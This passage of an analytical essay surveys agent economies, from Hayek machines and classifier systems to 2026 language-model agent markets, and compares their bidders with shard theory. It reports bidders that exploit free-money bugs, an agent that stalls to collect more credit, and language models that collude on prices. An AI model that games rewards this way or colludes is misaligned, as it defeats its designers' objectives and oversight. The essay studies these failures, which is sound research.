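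No one designed this division of labor, and cleaners and stackers are candidates for shards because it resembles context-triggered values. The strategy can fail when the next block needed lies under five or ten others, because there may be no stacker whose sequence of moves digs it out.

New bidders also often ruined attempts that the established bidders would have completed, so Baum and Durdanovic computed their success scores only over problems in which no new bidder took part. They argue that an operator can stop creating bidders at any time and keep the better performance. That is fair for a finished product, but the lower score, with new bidders included, matters more for a system that has to keep learning while it works.

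### Prices as estimates in Rush Hour

Rush Hour is a commercial puzzle played with cars and trucks that can move only forward or backward on a six-by-six grid. The player has to get one marked car out of the exit. The researchers trained the economy on the 40 puzzles that come with the game and on easier versions with some cars removed. Harder puzzles earned larger rewards, and puzzles with no cars removed earned far larger ones. Across all runs, the economy solved 15 of the full puzzles, though a typical run could solve only about five at a time and the best run nine. Genetic programming with the same instructions learned many of the reduced puzzles but never solved a full one.

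Baum and Durdanovic list every winning bid for one full puzzle, which paid 13. The payments can be worked out from these bids, ignoring tax and the share of profit that goes to a bidder's creator.

| Auction | Winner | Pays | Receives from next winner | Reward | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1052 | 6.75 | 7.37 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 1011 | 7.37 | 9.21 | 0 | 1.84 |
| 3 | 1006 | 9.21 | 13.74 | 0 | 4.53 |
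| 4 | 1198 | 13.74 | 13.85 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 1198 | 13.85 | 0 | 13 | −0.85 |

The bids rise as the exit clears, and the last bid is within 7 percent of the reward. Bidder 1198 bought the turn from itself in the fifth auction, so its real loss was 0.74, the difference between the 13.74 it paid for control and the 13 it collected. It could afford the loss because it was making money on other puzzles.

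With no discounting, a position that is certain to lead to a reward of 13 is worth 13 from the first move. The opening bid of 6.75 is therefore too low for this puzzle, but it makes sense as an average over all the positions in which bidder 1052 wins, many of which presumably lead to no reward. In Kwee and colleagues' small maze, where the trained bidders always reached the food, all bids settled at the full reward. One list of five auctions proves little by itself, but Baum and Durdanovic also plotted average bids over several hundred thousand puzzles. They found that the last bid tracked the payoff closely while the first stayed below it. In failed attempts, bids stayed low throughout. The prices therefore carry information about how close the system is to a solution, as Baum said in 1996 that market prices would.

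The profits are harder to interpret. Bidder 1006 made more than the other two profitable bidders combined, while the bidder that finished the puzzle lost money. If 1198 had bid 10 for its first turn, 1006 would have made less than a dollar for the same moves. A bidder's profit on a single run depends as much on its neighbors' errors as on its own contribution, so only the average over many runs indicates how useful it is.

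### Where the economy stopped improving

On Rubik's cube, Hayek3 made progress for a few days and then got stuck, under every combination of rewards and instructions the researchers tried. In one run it learned to solve 80 percent of cubes scrambled with 20 quarter-turns and 40 percent of those scrambled with 30. In another, which rewarded partial progress on fully scrambled cubes, it solved about ten of the small pieces in a fixed order, or the first layer and a little of the second. Baum and Durdanovic argue that each further step needs a longer sequence of moves that doesn't undo earlier work, and that random mutation takes exponentially longer to find longer sequences. Better prices wouldn't have helped, because the search failed to produce agents that could make further progress and there were none for the auction to select.

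The proposed remedy was to let bidders learn how to make other bidders. Some programs, called creation agents, write new programs or edit existing ones instead of bidding for control, and they earn a tenth of their creations' profit. When a creation agent modifies someone else's program, it splits the income equally with the holders of what the paper calls intellectual property in the original. Creation agents that produce profitable programs get richer and create more.

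Baum and Durdanovic tested this idea against a control in which the creation agents did the same work, but the researchers replaced each new program with a random mutant. After a week, the economy with real creations performed 30 to 50 percent better, so the creation agents had learned something about making good bidders. Some rewrote sequences of moves into useful stackers and cleaners, and others did things that the researchers couldn't understand. But the editing was slow, and the system ended up no better than the simpler one in which successful bidders copy themselves with mutations. The researchers concluded that the approach was probably not practical with the techniques they had.

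A more serious difficulty is that the results were hard to reproduce. Kwee and colleagues rebuilt Hayek4, the version for which Baum and Durdanovic reported a solution to blocks problems of any size, and wrote that "making Hayek stable still seems to remain an art". When they first installed by hand the five rules that make up the published solution, the system was building stacks 30 blocks high within 1,000 problems. Then they allowed new bidders to enter, with mutation still switched off, and progress slowed sharply. They thought this was probably because newcomers always bid slightly more than the incumbents and so always got a turn. Starting with no rules, their system usually reached five blocks and no more.

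Kwee and colleagues changed the original design by giving each bidder one rule instead of allowing several, paying a fixed reward whatever the size of the stack, and adding a second method of updating bids. Any of these changes could have affected the result. Still, theirs is the only independent attempt to reproduce the Blocks World result in the literature covered here, and their economy could run a good solution but could not discover it or protect it from newcomers.

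### Runs that broke the rules

Baum and Durdanovic's argument about newcomers depends on property rights and conservation of money. Their three kinds of evidence that these conditions matter vary widely in quality.

The first concerns property rights. One set of runs was identical to Hayek3 except that a lottery chose the winner of each auction, with each bidder's chances proportional to its bid, as some designers of classifier systems had recommended. The lottery violates property rights because an owner can lose control even if it outbids everyone. These runs never got past six blocks, even with NumCorrect, and made no progress on Rubik's cube.

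It also makes the choice of winner nearly random. Suppose 50 blocks are correct and the bids follow the earlier example, so the best stacker bids 52, a useless one bids 50, and a closer bids 50.5. The best stacker would always win an auction. In a lottery among a thousand bidders with nearly equal bids, it has almost no advantage over the useless one, and sooner or later a closer wins too early and ends the run with no reward. That would wreck the strategy however secure everyone's property was. The experiment shows that Hayek3 depended on the highest bid winning, but it can't separate the effect of property rights from the effect of noise.

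The tax on computation, which removes money from circulation, has a rough upper limit. Above it, the economy never got started or collapsed into what the researchers call essentially random agents. They could establish no difference among the rates that did work, which ranged from one hundred-thousandth to one ten-millionth of a unit of money per instruction. Good and bad bidders went broke together in the collapse, and because nobody profited, it isn't a case of drift.

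The most interesting evidence is also the least detailed. Baum and Durdanovic say that money entered the system from outside in several ways, for example when new bidders received starting capital from nowhere, and "more than once" because of bugs in the code. Each time, they report, the economy immediately learned to exploit the source of free money, and cooperation on the puzzles disappeared. They give no scores for these runs and don't describe what the bidders did, so a skeptic could reasonably dismiss this account.

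I would be a mistake, though, to ignore the bugs altogether.

Random mutation and the rule that profitable bidders survive were enough for bidders to find those loopholes, though nobody had planned the loopholes or selected bidders for finding them. The runs in which money entered the economy by accident are the closest example in this literature of drift that arose without an experimenter looking for it.

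### Parasites and shared rewards

Drift had appeared years earlier in classifier systems, the rule-based economies that Holland invented. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski describes parasites that gained wealth by activating useful rules without contributing anything themselves. The parasite in Holland's example went broke because its signal activated a successor that then couldn't act. The dangerous parasites send their signals when the situation already allows the successor to act.

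In the parcel example, suppose the door rule waits for a message meaning "the key is in hand". The key rule fetches the key and posts that message. A second rule, a parasite, posts the same message at the same moment without fetching anything. The door rule splits its payment of 60 between them, so each gets 30. If the key rule has been bidding 40 for its turn, it now loses 10 each time and eventually drops out. After that, the parasite still posts the message but no rule fetches the key, so the whole chain stops earning.

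Giving each turn a single owner prevents this particular exploit. In a Hayek machine, a bidder that does nothing must buy the whole turn before it can resell it. It profits only if the previous price was too low, and in that case its payment gives some of the missing value to the bidder that earned it.

Baum saw a problem in how classifier systems divide reward equally among active rules. Suppose four active rules share a reward of 100, so each gets 25. A fifth rule then becomes active and interferes with the task, reducing the reward to 90, so each rule gets 18. The fifth rule gains 18, while the other four lose 7 each. Selection will favor the fifth rule, and then others like it. This is a tragedy of the commons, named after shared pastures that herders ruin because each gains from adding another animal while the harm is spread among them all. Baum and Durdanovic think this helps explain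 why classifier systems rarely maintained stable chains of more than a few rules, while Hayek3 maintained chains of hundreds.

Demski recounts that the difficulty of assigning credit split the field. Researchers in the "Michigan" tradition stayed with Holland's competing rules. The "Pittsburgh" tradition, which Kenneth De Jong and a colleague founded, evolved entire sets of rules and judged each set by its overall performance. An individual rule then receives no reward of its own, so it can't gain at the expense of the others. But a useless rule can still survive in a good set, and the method no longer identifies which rule earned the reward. Demski regards backpropagation, which passes error signals backward through a neural network, as the correct version of what the bucket brigade was meant to do.

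### Rules that are right often enough

Another fault in classifier systems arises when one rule covers several situations but has only one strength for all of them. It can occur without a parasite or a shared reward.

Suppose a general rule recommends the same action in two equally common states, earning 1000 in state X and nothing in state Y, for an average of 500. A specialist rule recommends the right action in Y, which earns 200. If bids follow average earnings, the general rule outbids the specialist in Y every time, so the system averages 500 when it could average 600. Holland's bonus for specific rules would have to multiply the specialist's bid by more than 2.5 to change the outcome.

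In *Towards a Theory of Strong Overgeneral Classifiers*, Kovacs, Martin and Spears (2001) call such rules strong overgenerals and describe them as the Achilles' heel of traditional Michigan-style systems. The problem depends on the two states having unequal rewards. If the right action earned a reward of 1000 in both states, the general rule would still average 500, but the specialist in Y would earn 1000 and win easily.

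*Strength or Accuracy?* (Kovacs, Lanzi and colleagues, 2000) shows that this problem arises even when the designer gives the same reward for every success, because any nontrivial task with several steps has unequal Q-values. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a final reward of 100, the right action is worth 100 on the last step and about 48 seven steps earlier. A rule that is right on the last step and worthless at the earlier one averages 50, so it outbids a specialist that is always right at the earlier step.

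The same rule could survive in a Hayek machine such as Hayek3, where a bidder computes its bid from the state and so can bid high in X and nothing in Y. But where each bidder has one fixed bid, as in Hayek4, rivals can drive the general rule out. If it bids 500 everywhere, a newcomer that acts only in X can bid 501 and make a profit of 499. The general rule then wins only in Y, where it loses 500 each time until it is bankrupt. The newcomer adds nothing to what the system earns in X, but once the general rule is bankrupt, the specialist can win in Y. This happens only if mutation produces such a newcomer and the highest bid wins.

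In 1995, the computer scientist Stewart Wilson introduced a different kind of system, called XCS. Each rule in XCS predicts the reward for its action, and the system breeds rules according to how accurate their predictions are. The general rule predicts 500 and is wrong by 500 every time, so XCS rarely breeds from it. The specialist predicts 200 and is right. XCS also keeps a rule that accurately predicts 0 for the wrong action in Y. That rule would go broke in a market, where rules aren't paid for knowing that an action fails, but in XCS it corrects the general rule's inflated estimate.

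According to Bull, XCS has found optimal solutions to a number of well-known test problems, and it and its descendants have done well in practical work, especially data mining. However, Kovacs (2004), in *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems*, finds a weakness in XCS. If the right action in some state earns a reward of 0 or 400 at random, even the correct rule predicts the reward badly, and a broader rule with steadier rewards can look fitter even though it recommends the wrong action. Kovacs derived this from a drastically simplified model of classifier systems, so the analysis shows which kinds of rule can go wrong but gives less evidence of how often they do in practice.

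XCS is relevant to agent economies mainly as a contrast. It solved the problem of strong overgenerals by no longer making a rule's survival depend on how much the rule earns. Its successes are therefore not evidence that selection for profit works. If anything, they suggest that researchers who wanted reliable rules did better without such selection.

### Four kinds of drift

The failures in these systems and in Chang and colleagues' experiments result from four ways a bidder can profit without helping the system.

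| Kind of drift | Source of the profit | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeiting | Money that no task reward backs | Bugs in Baum and Durdanovic's code; market bubbles | Conservation of money |
| Free riding | A share of what other bidders earned | Parasites; shared rewards | One owner at a time |
| Cross-subsidy | Gains in one state that cover harm in another | Strong overgenerals | Bids that depend on the state; scoring by accuracy |
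| Monopoly | A turn that no suitable rival contests | The bidder that stays put for 0.3 a step | Clones |

The remedies don't substitute for one another. Conserving money doesn't stop a strong overgeneral rule, whose income is genuine, and property rights don't prevent monopoly. The evidence for these failures is also uneven. Chang and colleagues measured monopoly and bubbles directly, while the evidence for cross-subsidy comes from Kovacs's analysis of simplified systems. For free riding, the sources here provide only arguments and researchers' recollections of what went wrong.

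Drift can also be harmless. In Kwee and colleagues' maze, the trained economy included a bidder that only set the memory bit to 1 before the robot moved north. This step was necessary only because the bidder that moved north had evolved to require a 1, though it could have ignored the memory. The extra bidder remained in the economy because it paid 100 and received 100, and the task did not charge for the wasted step.

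Conversely, a rule can help the system earn reward and still lose money. A human programmer would naturally give the highest bid to whichever rule should act first, and that rule would then lose money on every sale. Baum noticed this in 1996, and the economists Martin Lettau and Harald Uhlig noticed it independently. As a result, some good programs can be written in a system's language but can't survive in its economy. Baum and Durdanovic blame this for the limits of Hayek1, which solved large blocks problems only when it received extra rewards along the way.

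None of the bidders in these experiments could represent the payment rules or the existence of other bidders. Their inputs described blocks, cars or the squares next to a robot, and they found loopholes by chance, through mutation. A bidder that could read the payment rules might find the same loopholes faster, or find others that blind search would never reach. Experiments with bidders this simple cannot show which remedies would work against it.

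The tasks also had rewards that matched what the designers wanted almost perfectly, since a stack either copies the template or doesn't. The problem of a reward failing to capture the designer's wishes, which is separate from drift, therefore hardly arose. The Rubik's cube runs came closest. One of them rewarded each colored square in the right place, and the economy learned to get about 20 more squares right and then end the attempt with the cube still unsolved.

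Baum and Durdanovic reported bids, population sizes and the number of problems solved, but they didn't remove bidders one at a time to see how performance changed, although even these small systems would have allowed it. Hayek3 had about a thousand stackers, all profitable enough to survive, and nobody knows how many of them it needed.

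## Experiments with economies of language-model agents

Unlike the bidders in Hayek3 and its relatives, a language model can read the rules of its own economy if someone writes them into its instructions. In 2026, researchers built three agent economies out of language models, and the systems differ most in what sets the prices. In the first, a fixed formula sets them. In the second, each bidder has a small separate network that sets them. In the third, the language model itself reads the payment rule and produces a bid.

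### Economy of Minds

Qi and colleagues published the first system, Economy of Minds, in June 2026. Each bidder has a wake-up prompt, an action prompt, a fixed bid and a store of wealth. At every step, a language model shared by all bidders applies each wake-up prompt to the current state and outputs yes or no. The highest bidder with a yes wins the turn and pays the previous winner, and the model then follows the new winner's action prompt. The last bidder to act receives the task's reward.

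Bidders also pay rent at intervals, and the system deletes those that run out of money. Some replacements are variations on the richest bidder's prompts, and others are corrected versions of a bankrupt bidder's. If a bidder goes bankrupt during a training task, the system deletes it, restores the other bidders' wealth to what it was before the task, and reruns the task. This partly closes a gap in the old argument about newcomers, because sellers don't keep the money from a sale that bankrupts the buyer, though they keep what they earned from that buyer on earlier tasks.

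The first time a newcomer wakes up, the system sets its bid by adding a small premium to the highest bid among the rivals that are also awake. If they bid 3 and 5 and the premium is 0.1, the newcomer bids 5.1 and wins. Its bid then stays fixed. This rule ensures that the system tries every new prompt at least once. Kwee and colleagues suspected that a similar feature, which made newcomers always outbid incumbents, slowed down their rebuilt Hayek4. Qi and colleagues freeze the population before testing, so the problem doesn't affect their test scores.

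They also tried letting the language model generate the bids, giving every bidder the same bid, and tying bids to wealth as Holland did. They report that the fixed rule worked best but give no scores for the alternatives. This is unfortunate because model-generated bids would have been the most informative case for the question of drift.

### Best runs and average runs

Most of the experiments limit what each bidder can do. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the population starts with planners, executors and verifiers whose answers have limits of 64 to 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), too few for a long solution. On Finance-Agent-Bench, which asks questions about company filings, each bidder can use only one of four tools. The experiments usually compare the bidders with a single model that has no such limits.

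| Task | Economy, mean | Economy, best | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, with Llama-3.1-8B (% correct) | 43.9 | 57.0 | 51.9, one unrestricted model |
| Finance-Agent-Bench (% correct) | 52.5 | 65.0 | 45.0, one unrestricted model; 50.0, several models debating |
| FrontierScience-Research (% correct) | 8.5 | 20.0 | 1.8 mean and 5.0 best, unrestricted agents that share experience |
| Cloudcast (cost, lower is better) | 673 | 657 | 930, an evolutionary coding program |

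Training raised the MATH score from 15.9 percent to a mean of 43.9, a large improvement with such short answers. The headline figure of 57.0 percent comes from the best run. The single model scored 51.9, eight points above the mean, so the results don't show that a typical economy beats an unrestricted model. The 51.9 is also an officially published figure, which Qi and colleagues did not measure under their own conditions. With another model, Gemma-2-9B, the reported score rose from 4.2 to 45.1 percent, against 44.3 for the single model.

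In the plotted finance run, the score rose from 45 to 60 percent over 30 training tasks. The test has only 20 questions, so each is worth five points, and the economy's mean lead over the debating models is half a question.

The strongest result is on Cloudcast, where the task is to improve a program that routes data between cloud providers as cheaply as possible. All the methods used the same language model, and the economy needed 30 episodes, while the coding program ran for 300 iterations. Sampling many attempts from several agents without a market brought the cost no lower than 999.

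In the last task, the bidders arrange a neural network's computations on a chip, and the score combines energy and delay, so lower is better. The economy scored 39.3, a single language model 43.1, and a specialized program without a language model 80.2. Most of the economy's improvement over the specialized program therefore came from using a language model at all.

### How much the market contributes

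Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. On the finance questions, the results were:

| Version | Mean (%) | Best (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5 | 65.0 |
| No auction | 48.0 | 58.5 |
| No copies of rich bidders | 33.5 | 60.0 |
| No corrected versions of failed bidders | 26.0 | 40.0 |

Removing the auction lowered the score by 4.5 points, less than one question. Without corrected prompts, the economy's score ended far below its initial 45 percent, so much of the benefit comes from rewriting prompts after failures. Wealth matters because it determines which prompts the system rewrites, but the experiment doesn't compare it with a simpler signal, such as how often a prompt took part in a failed attempt.

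On MATH, the researchers varied the rent and rewards. Raising rent tenfold lowered the mean score from 43.9 to 41.8, quadrupling rewards lowered it to 40.9, and cutting rewards to a fifth lowered it to 39.0. The best run's score fell by 10 to 13 points, so the original settings' advantage was much larger in their one excellent run than in their average.

A case study on the scientific questions follows one family of executors whose descendants acted in nine of eleven successful episodes. Their prompt grew from four general instructions to eight, including ones to compare the number of equations with the number of unknowns and to substitute the answer back into the original equations. Qi and colleagues argue that separate verifiers then became less necessary and that chains of bidders got shorter. The trend toward shorter chains is doubtful. Episode 11 took ten turns and episode 33 only three,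 but episode 8 had also taken three, and episode 36 took ten again.

The researchers also worried that a bidder with access to every tool would take over, so they added one to the finance economy. It multiplied briefly, then shrank back to a single copy, while some kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight copies. They attribute this to its prompt, which had filled up with general cautions. The fixed bid could be another reason. A generalist bids the same amount in every situation, so specialists can outbid it for valuable turns and leave it the less valuable ones, much as a newcomer can drive out a strong overgeneral rule.

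Qi and colleagues address deliberate abuse only in theory. They extend their bankruptcy argument from single overbidders to colluding groups, and prove that a group dies out if it and any surviving part of it lose money in dealings with outsiders. A group that at least breaks even can persist and, they note, may even form a monopoly.

No bidder in Economy of Minds computes its profit. The system selects prompts by profit, much as Hayek3 selected programs, so the study can't show that a language model intentionally seeks profit. Gemp and colleagues likewise write that these agents "are not economic actors".

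### Bidders that look one sale ahead

In their own system, from October 2026, each bidder pairs a frozen language model, which does the work, with a small network that learns to bid. The network estimates the value of a turn as the expected price at the next sale minus the cost of running the model, then bids that value times a multiplier below one. If the expected resale price is 10 cents and running the model costs 2 cents, the turn is worth 8 cents to the bidder. With a multiplier of 0.75, it bids 6 cents and, if it wins and the forecast is right, keeps 2 cents.

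Economists call this shading a bid, and bidders need to do it because winners here pay their full bid. Gemp and colleagues chose this payment rule because, without exact clones, the original Vickrey formula needs subsidies and the credit-conserving rule passes too little money back to earlier bidders. They ruled out clones because clones leave bidders no profit, so nobody who earns money from a model would create a copy to compete with it.

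The first experiment tested what happens without competition. Bidders act as translators between pairs of languages, the task pays $1 for a text in the right language, and every translation has a cost. With one translator per pair, a bidder with no rival lowers its bid toward zero. The translator before it then can't cover its costs and goes bankrupt. This leaves another bidder without a rival one step earlier, and the whole chain collapses. With two translators per pair and slightly different costs, two of the four learning methods kept the market going. With four translators per pair, all four methods did.

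The clearest success on harder tasks was a simulated news market, in which some bidders searched separate collections of invented documents and another wrote the answer. The market answered 73.4 percent of questions correctly, compared with 48.4 percent for a single copy of the same small model using all the collections. A much larger model got 78.8 percent at about ten times the market's cost. On hard mathematics problems, using an auction to decide when to stop revising gave 74.8 percent accuracy, compared with 72.6 percent when a model was prompted to decide. On HotpotQA, where an answer depends on facts from two paragraphs, the market only matched a single small model (85.0 percent against 84.8) and cost about eight times as much.

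Much of the cost, and perhaps much of the skill, comes from an additional language model called the assessor. In the news market, it scores every bidder from 0 to 10 on how useful it would be next, and each bidding network sees little besides its own score. The assessor's prompt requires it to give the answer writer a 0 or 1 while facts are missing. The published comparison doesn't include a router that gives each turn to the highest-scoring bidder, so it is hard to tell what the prices add.

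Learning from profit can also fail, as it did in the news market. When the bidders learned with proximal policy optimization, which reinforces whatever brings above-average profit, the success rate was 40.0 percent, lower than a single model's. Gemp and colleagues attribute this to competition, which shrinks margins over time. When a bidder used to earning 4 cents a turn wins and earns only 1 cent, the algorithm treats the win as a below-average result and the bidder bids less next time, although losing would earn it nothing. The successful method lowers the multiplier after each win and raises it after each loss. This underbidding harms the system, but it isn't drift, because the bidder loses profitable turns too.

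All these bidders, like those of Chang and colleagues, consider only the next sale. The researchers leave collusion and malicious bidding for future work.

### Bids as shares of future reward

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, drop wealth and bankruptcy altogether and train the language models themselves. A bid is now a fraction, the share of its income that the winner passes back to the previous winner. If b is the winning bid at turn t and r the reward there, then

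v(t) = r(t) + b(t+1) · v(t+1)

credit(t) = (1 − b(t)) · v(t)

In the parcel example, suppose the key, door and parcel bidders win with bids of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. The parcel bidder collects 100, keeps 20 and passes back 80. The door bidder keeps 32 of the 80 and passes back 48. The key bidder keeps 38.4 of the 48, and the system discards the remaining 9.6.

Each bidder is a separate model with its own weights, and it learns to act and to bid in different ways. A policy-gradient method makes an action more likely if its credit is above the bidder's average. The bidder learns to bid from replays, in which the system returns to a turn that two bidders competed for, lets the runner-up act instead, and plays on to the end. The system then trains the original winner to prefer whichever bid led to more total reward. A bidder therefore learns to act from its own share of the credit but to bid from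 the whole system's reward. The researchers acknowledge that the need for replays rules out tasks that can't be rewound.

In the main test, a logger, a miner and a smith agent try to make an iron pickaxe in Minecraft. In new worlds the economy averaged 41.5 out of 140 points, against 20.3 for a single model trained with the same amount of computation but with a third of the weights. The economy also scored higher at robot navigation (1.23 against 0.52) and at answering questions by searching documents (21 against 9 percent).

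Learned bids raised the score. With the same trained actions, the system scored 27.2 points with untrained bids and 25.4 with the best alternative method of choosing who acts. When the researchers kept the auction but split the credit randomly, training reached about 31 points instead of 42. This is better evidence that the payments themselves matter than the other two systems provide.

The formula could still allow drift. Suppose the next turn is the last. One action leads to a state where the next winner bids 0.8 and earns 10, so 8 comes back. Another leads to a state where the next winner bids 0.6 and earns 12, so 7.2 comes back. The update favors the first action, although the second is better for the system. None of the ablations tests whether this happens.

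An agent can also earn more by delaying. In one published episode, a page opened on the second turn already stated the answer, but the "finder" bid 0.8 and won four more turns, using three of them to look up words on that page. By the formula, it kept 59 percent of the reward in total, whereas answering at once would have left it with 20 percent. The training doesn't encourage this, because it credits each turn separately and answering at once earns more for that turn, but a bidder that maximized its total income would do better to delay.

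These models' prompt includes a full explanation of the payment rule, but it also instructs them to bid 0.8 when "I am the bottleneck desk" and 0 when they can't help. Because they are told to report their usefulness and are trained on the common reward, they have little reason to bid strategically.

### When language models set their own prices

Other experiments in 2026 let language models price their own work outside a learning economy. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six models to predict whether they would solve each of 93 programming tasks. The models solved between 75 and 81 percent of the tasks, but their average predictions ranged from 61 to 93 percent. The researchers turned each prediction into an asking price, with a $2 penalty for failure. A model won the job if its price was below a random limit between $0 and $1.

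Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave itself a 93 percent chance of solving a task, so, leaving out the small cost of computation, it had to ask for about 15 cents to break even. GPT-5.2 gave itself a 63 percent chance and had to ask for $1.16, which was over the limit. Gemini won 85 percent of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5 percent, although both solved 80.6 percent of the tasks. Gemini was the most overconfident model in this experiment, but selection by profit would have favored it, because it made the most money, about four times as much as the much better calibrated Claude Opus 4.5.

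In a live version, the models set their own prices, and the market solved 29 of 50 tasks. An identical rerun solved 23, while 27 were solved when a single model assigned the work. Fradkin and Krishnan attribute the drop in the rerun mainly to Gemini, whose aggressive bids took jobs from models better suited to them. This overbidding harmed the system, but poor self-knowledge is enough to explain it, without assuming that Gemini intended to win.

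Models also make mistakes when they are told exactly what winning is worth. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, gave older models a private value between 0 and 49 and had them bid in a Vickrey auction, where bidding the true value is always best. All four bid too low on average, by amounts from 0.5 for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 5.3 for Gemma 3 27B. The researchers picked models that still make errors, and report that more capable ones already bid close to their true value. Laying out the possible outcomes in the prompt cut errors by about half. The models' written plans showed no matching gain in understanding, so a stated plan is weak evidence of why a model bid as it did.

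Collusion has better support, though mostly among sellers. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) and *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) both review experiments in which language models came to set prices above the competitive level without being told to cooperate. *Who Leads and Who Collects* reports that the models reached these prices quickly and without communicating, and that their written plans mentioned a fear of price wars. It also reports that small changes in the prompt's wording altered the result.

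Agents that bid for control of a shared task are buyers, so they would collude by keeping bids low rather than prices high. In the translation market, a lack of rivals was enough to make the whole chain fail, and rivals that agreed not to compete could have the same effect.

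## Do the bidders resemble shards?

Shard theorists describe values in the language of auctions. Active shards "bid" for plans, and Turner has called the whole collection a "shard economy". Shards resemble bidders in some ways but not others, and the resemblance also depends on the agent economy being considered.

| Feature | Bidder | Shard |
|---|---|---|
| What brings it into play | A high bid in the current state | A context like those of past reinforcement |
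| What past reward leaves behind | Wealth, offspring, sometimes adjusted bids | A stronger tendency to become active |
| What it competes for | Sole control of the next action | Influence on a plan that many shards shape |
| What a bid costs | Money, whatever happens afterward | Nothing at the time |
| What it favors | States that its bidding rule prices highly | Things in the world model, such as juice |
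| Planning ability | None in Holland's rules, a language model's in recent systems | None of its own by default |
| World model | Private in most systems, shared in Economy of Minds | Shared |

### Triggers and the memory of reward

A shard becomes active in circumstances like those in which reward strengthened it. In a famous kind of experiment, people followed cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat, which Turner attributes to past rewards for deference in similar situations. The theory could not easily explain people becoming especially deferential around chihuahuas. Triggers can also be very narrow. For example, Turner thinks he may have a shard against taking COVID tests because a positive result once meant isolating alone.

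The specialists in Hayek3 fit this description fairly well, since a cleaner wins only when wrong blocks keep everyone else's bids low. Economy of Minds fits better, because each bidder's wake-up prompt determines whether it enters the auction. But shards can have triggers that most bidders lack. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), Pope said that the context can be a person's own state of mind. A shard might become active when someone is thinking rudely, and push the next thought toward politeness. The closest equivalent in the older economies is the one-bit memory in Hayek4.

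Reward strengthens shards and bidders in similar ways. According to Pope and colleagues, when a shard leads to reinforcement, the circuits behind it become more likely to activate in similar situations. A bidder that brings reward gets richer, so its wealth looks like a record of past reinforcement. In a Hayek machine, however, wealth only limits how much a bidder can offer, so it is a poor measure of influence. A shard's strength is more like that of Holland's classifiers, whose strength also determines how much they bid.

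Holland's classifiers also resemble shards in that several can be active at once and they run no search. But this design is also the one most open to free riding. Shard theory therefore needs an account of how reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it and not the ones that happened to be present. In *Shard Theory: An Overview*, David Udell (2022) expects the brain's hardwired reward circuits to be bad at this, since they can't reason about which thoughts led to which outcomes. Turner has said he wishes he knew how people get better at it, and guesses that a crude inborn method somehow gives rise to a more sophisticated one.

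Market outcomes also depend on what else the system could have done. Suppose a habit earns 50 in a situation where another action would earn 60. In an auction, a bidder for the better action can offer up to 60, which the habit can't match without a loss. If reward simply strengthens whatever preceded it, the habit gets stronger every time it earns 50. LawrenceC gives the extreme example of a learner that starts with pessimistic estimates and always takes the action that looks best. Once it finds any path to reward, it repeats that path forever.

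Shard theorists expect values to depend heavily on such accidents of early experience. An auction reduces this dependence only if some agent bids for the better action and sometimes gets to act. This is one reason Qi and colleagues make every new agent outbid its rivals the first time it activates.

### What a shard's bid does

In an auction, a bid is a number and the highest number wins. A shard's bid is harder to define. LawrenceC gives the example of a baby that has learned to like juice. The juice shard might bring a memory of drinking juice to mind, if such memories have led the baby's planner to produce plans for getting juice in the past. It doesn't vote directly for an action such as reaching. If the shard has never drawn the baby's attention to a juice pouch, it is no more likely to do that than anything else. LawrenceC notes that shard theory doesn't specify what form the bids take,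 how much weight each shard has, or how the planner combines the bids.

The outcome can depend on how the planner combines the shards. In Shabadi and Mallik's example, a bidder that gains 10 from going left wins the auction against two that would each gain 6 from going right. In one simple proposal for neural networks, shards are circuits that each add to the scores of the possible actions. Going right would then score 12 and going left 10. With softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, the network would go right about 88 percent of the time. The two smaller shards would usually win without negotiating or detecting each other, because the network adds up their contributions.

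Shards also have no budget. A bidder that pays 60 for a turn is immediately 60 poorer, so it can't bid high everywhere for long. A shard that pushes hard for a plan can push just as hard the next time. Any penalty comes later, if the plan goes worse than expected and credit assignment traces that back to the shard. The argument that overbidders go broke therefore doesn't apply to shards. Shards also don't produce anything like a market price, which an observer could read as an estimate of future reward.

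On the other hand, prices expose bidders to a kind of exploitation that shards may escape. In a market bubble, earlier bidders profit from a later bidder's inflated estimate. In *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, Turner argues that values don't have this problem. A candy shard directs the planner toward candy, rather than grading plans that the planner optimizes for a high grade. The planner therefore has no incentive to look for the shard's errors, and the shard doesn't have to evaluate every conceivable plan sensibly.

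Pope gives a related example on AXRP, in which researchers trained a classifier on 200 examples of positive and negative sentiment and used it to steer a language model toward positive text. The classifier worked for gentle steering, but a search for the sentence it scores highest would probably find nonsense.

This seems right for shards that shape a plan together. It is less convincing if one learned component supplies the reward for another, because training then pushes the second to find the first one's errors. Pope's own account of how people learn to think includes components that supply reward to others.

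### Who does the planning

According to LawrenceC, a main difference between shard theory and theories that divide the mind into subagents is that shards do no planning of their own. By default, they carry out strategies learned through reinforcement. The essay that introduced the theory says that "shards are not full subagents" and estimates that most are optimizers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is one. On Turner's account, shards can still cause a great deal of planning, because they direct the planner and world model that the whole mind shares.

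A reader asked Turner whether even a very complicated shard, such as one for earning money in the stock market, would not count as an agent. Turner guessed that even the most advanced shards have no private world models to consult in isolation from the rest, though he said he was relatively ignorant about how advanced shards behave. He had not wanted readers to think he and Pope were "positing a bunch of homunculi", or little people inside the head.

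Another commenter thought that shards might have separate world models after all. People who are upset find it easier to remember upsetting things, so different shards may have access to different memories. The commenter cited a theory that someone choosing between an apple and a chocolate bar recalls past experiences of each, and that these memories are stored in separate brain networks that have to take turns feeding into the decision. The memory that juice tastes sweet would then be both a shard and a tiny model of the world. If this is how people decide, shards are closer to bidders than Turner's answer suggests.

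The economies differ in whether their bidders share a model. Xu and colleagues train a separate set of weights for every bidder. Qi and colleagues describe their bidders as having their own priors and partial observations, but each bidder only directs a shared language model for one turn, much as Turner's shards direct a shared planner.

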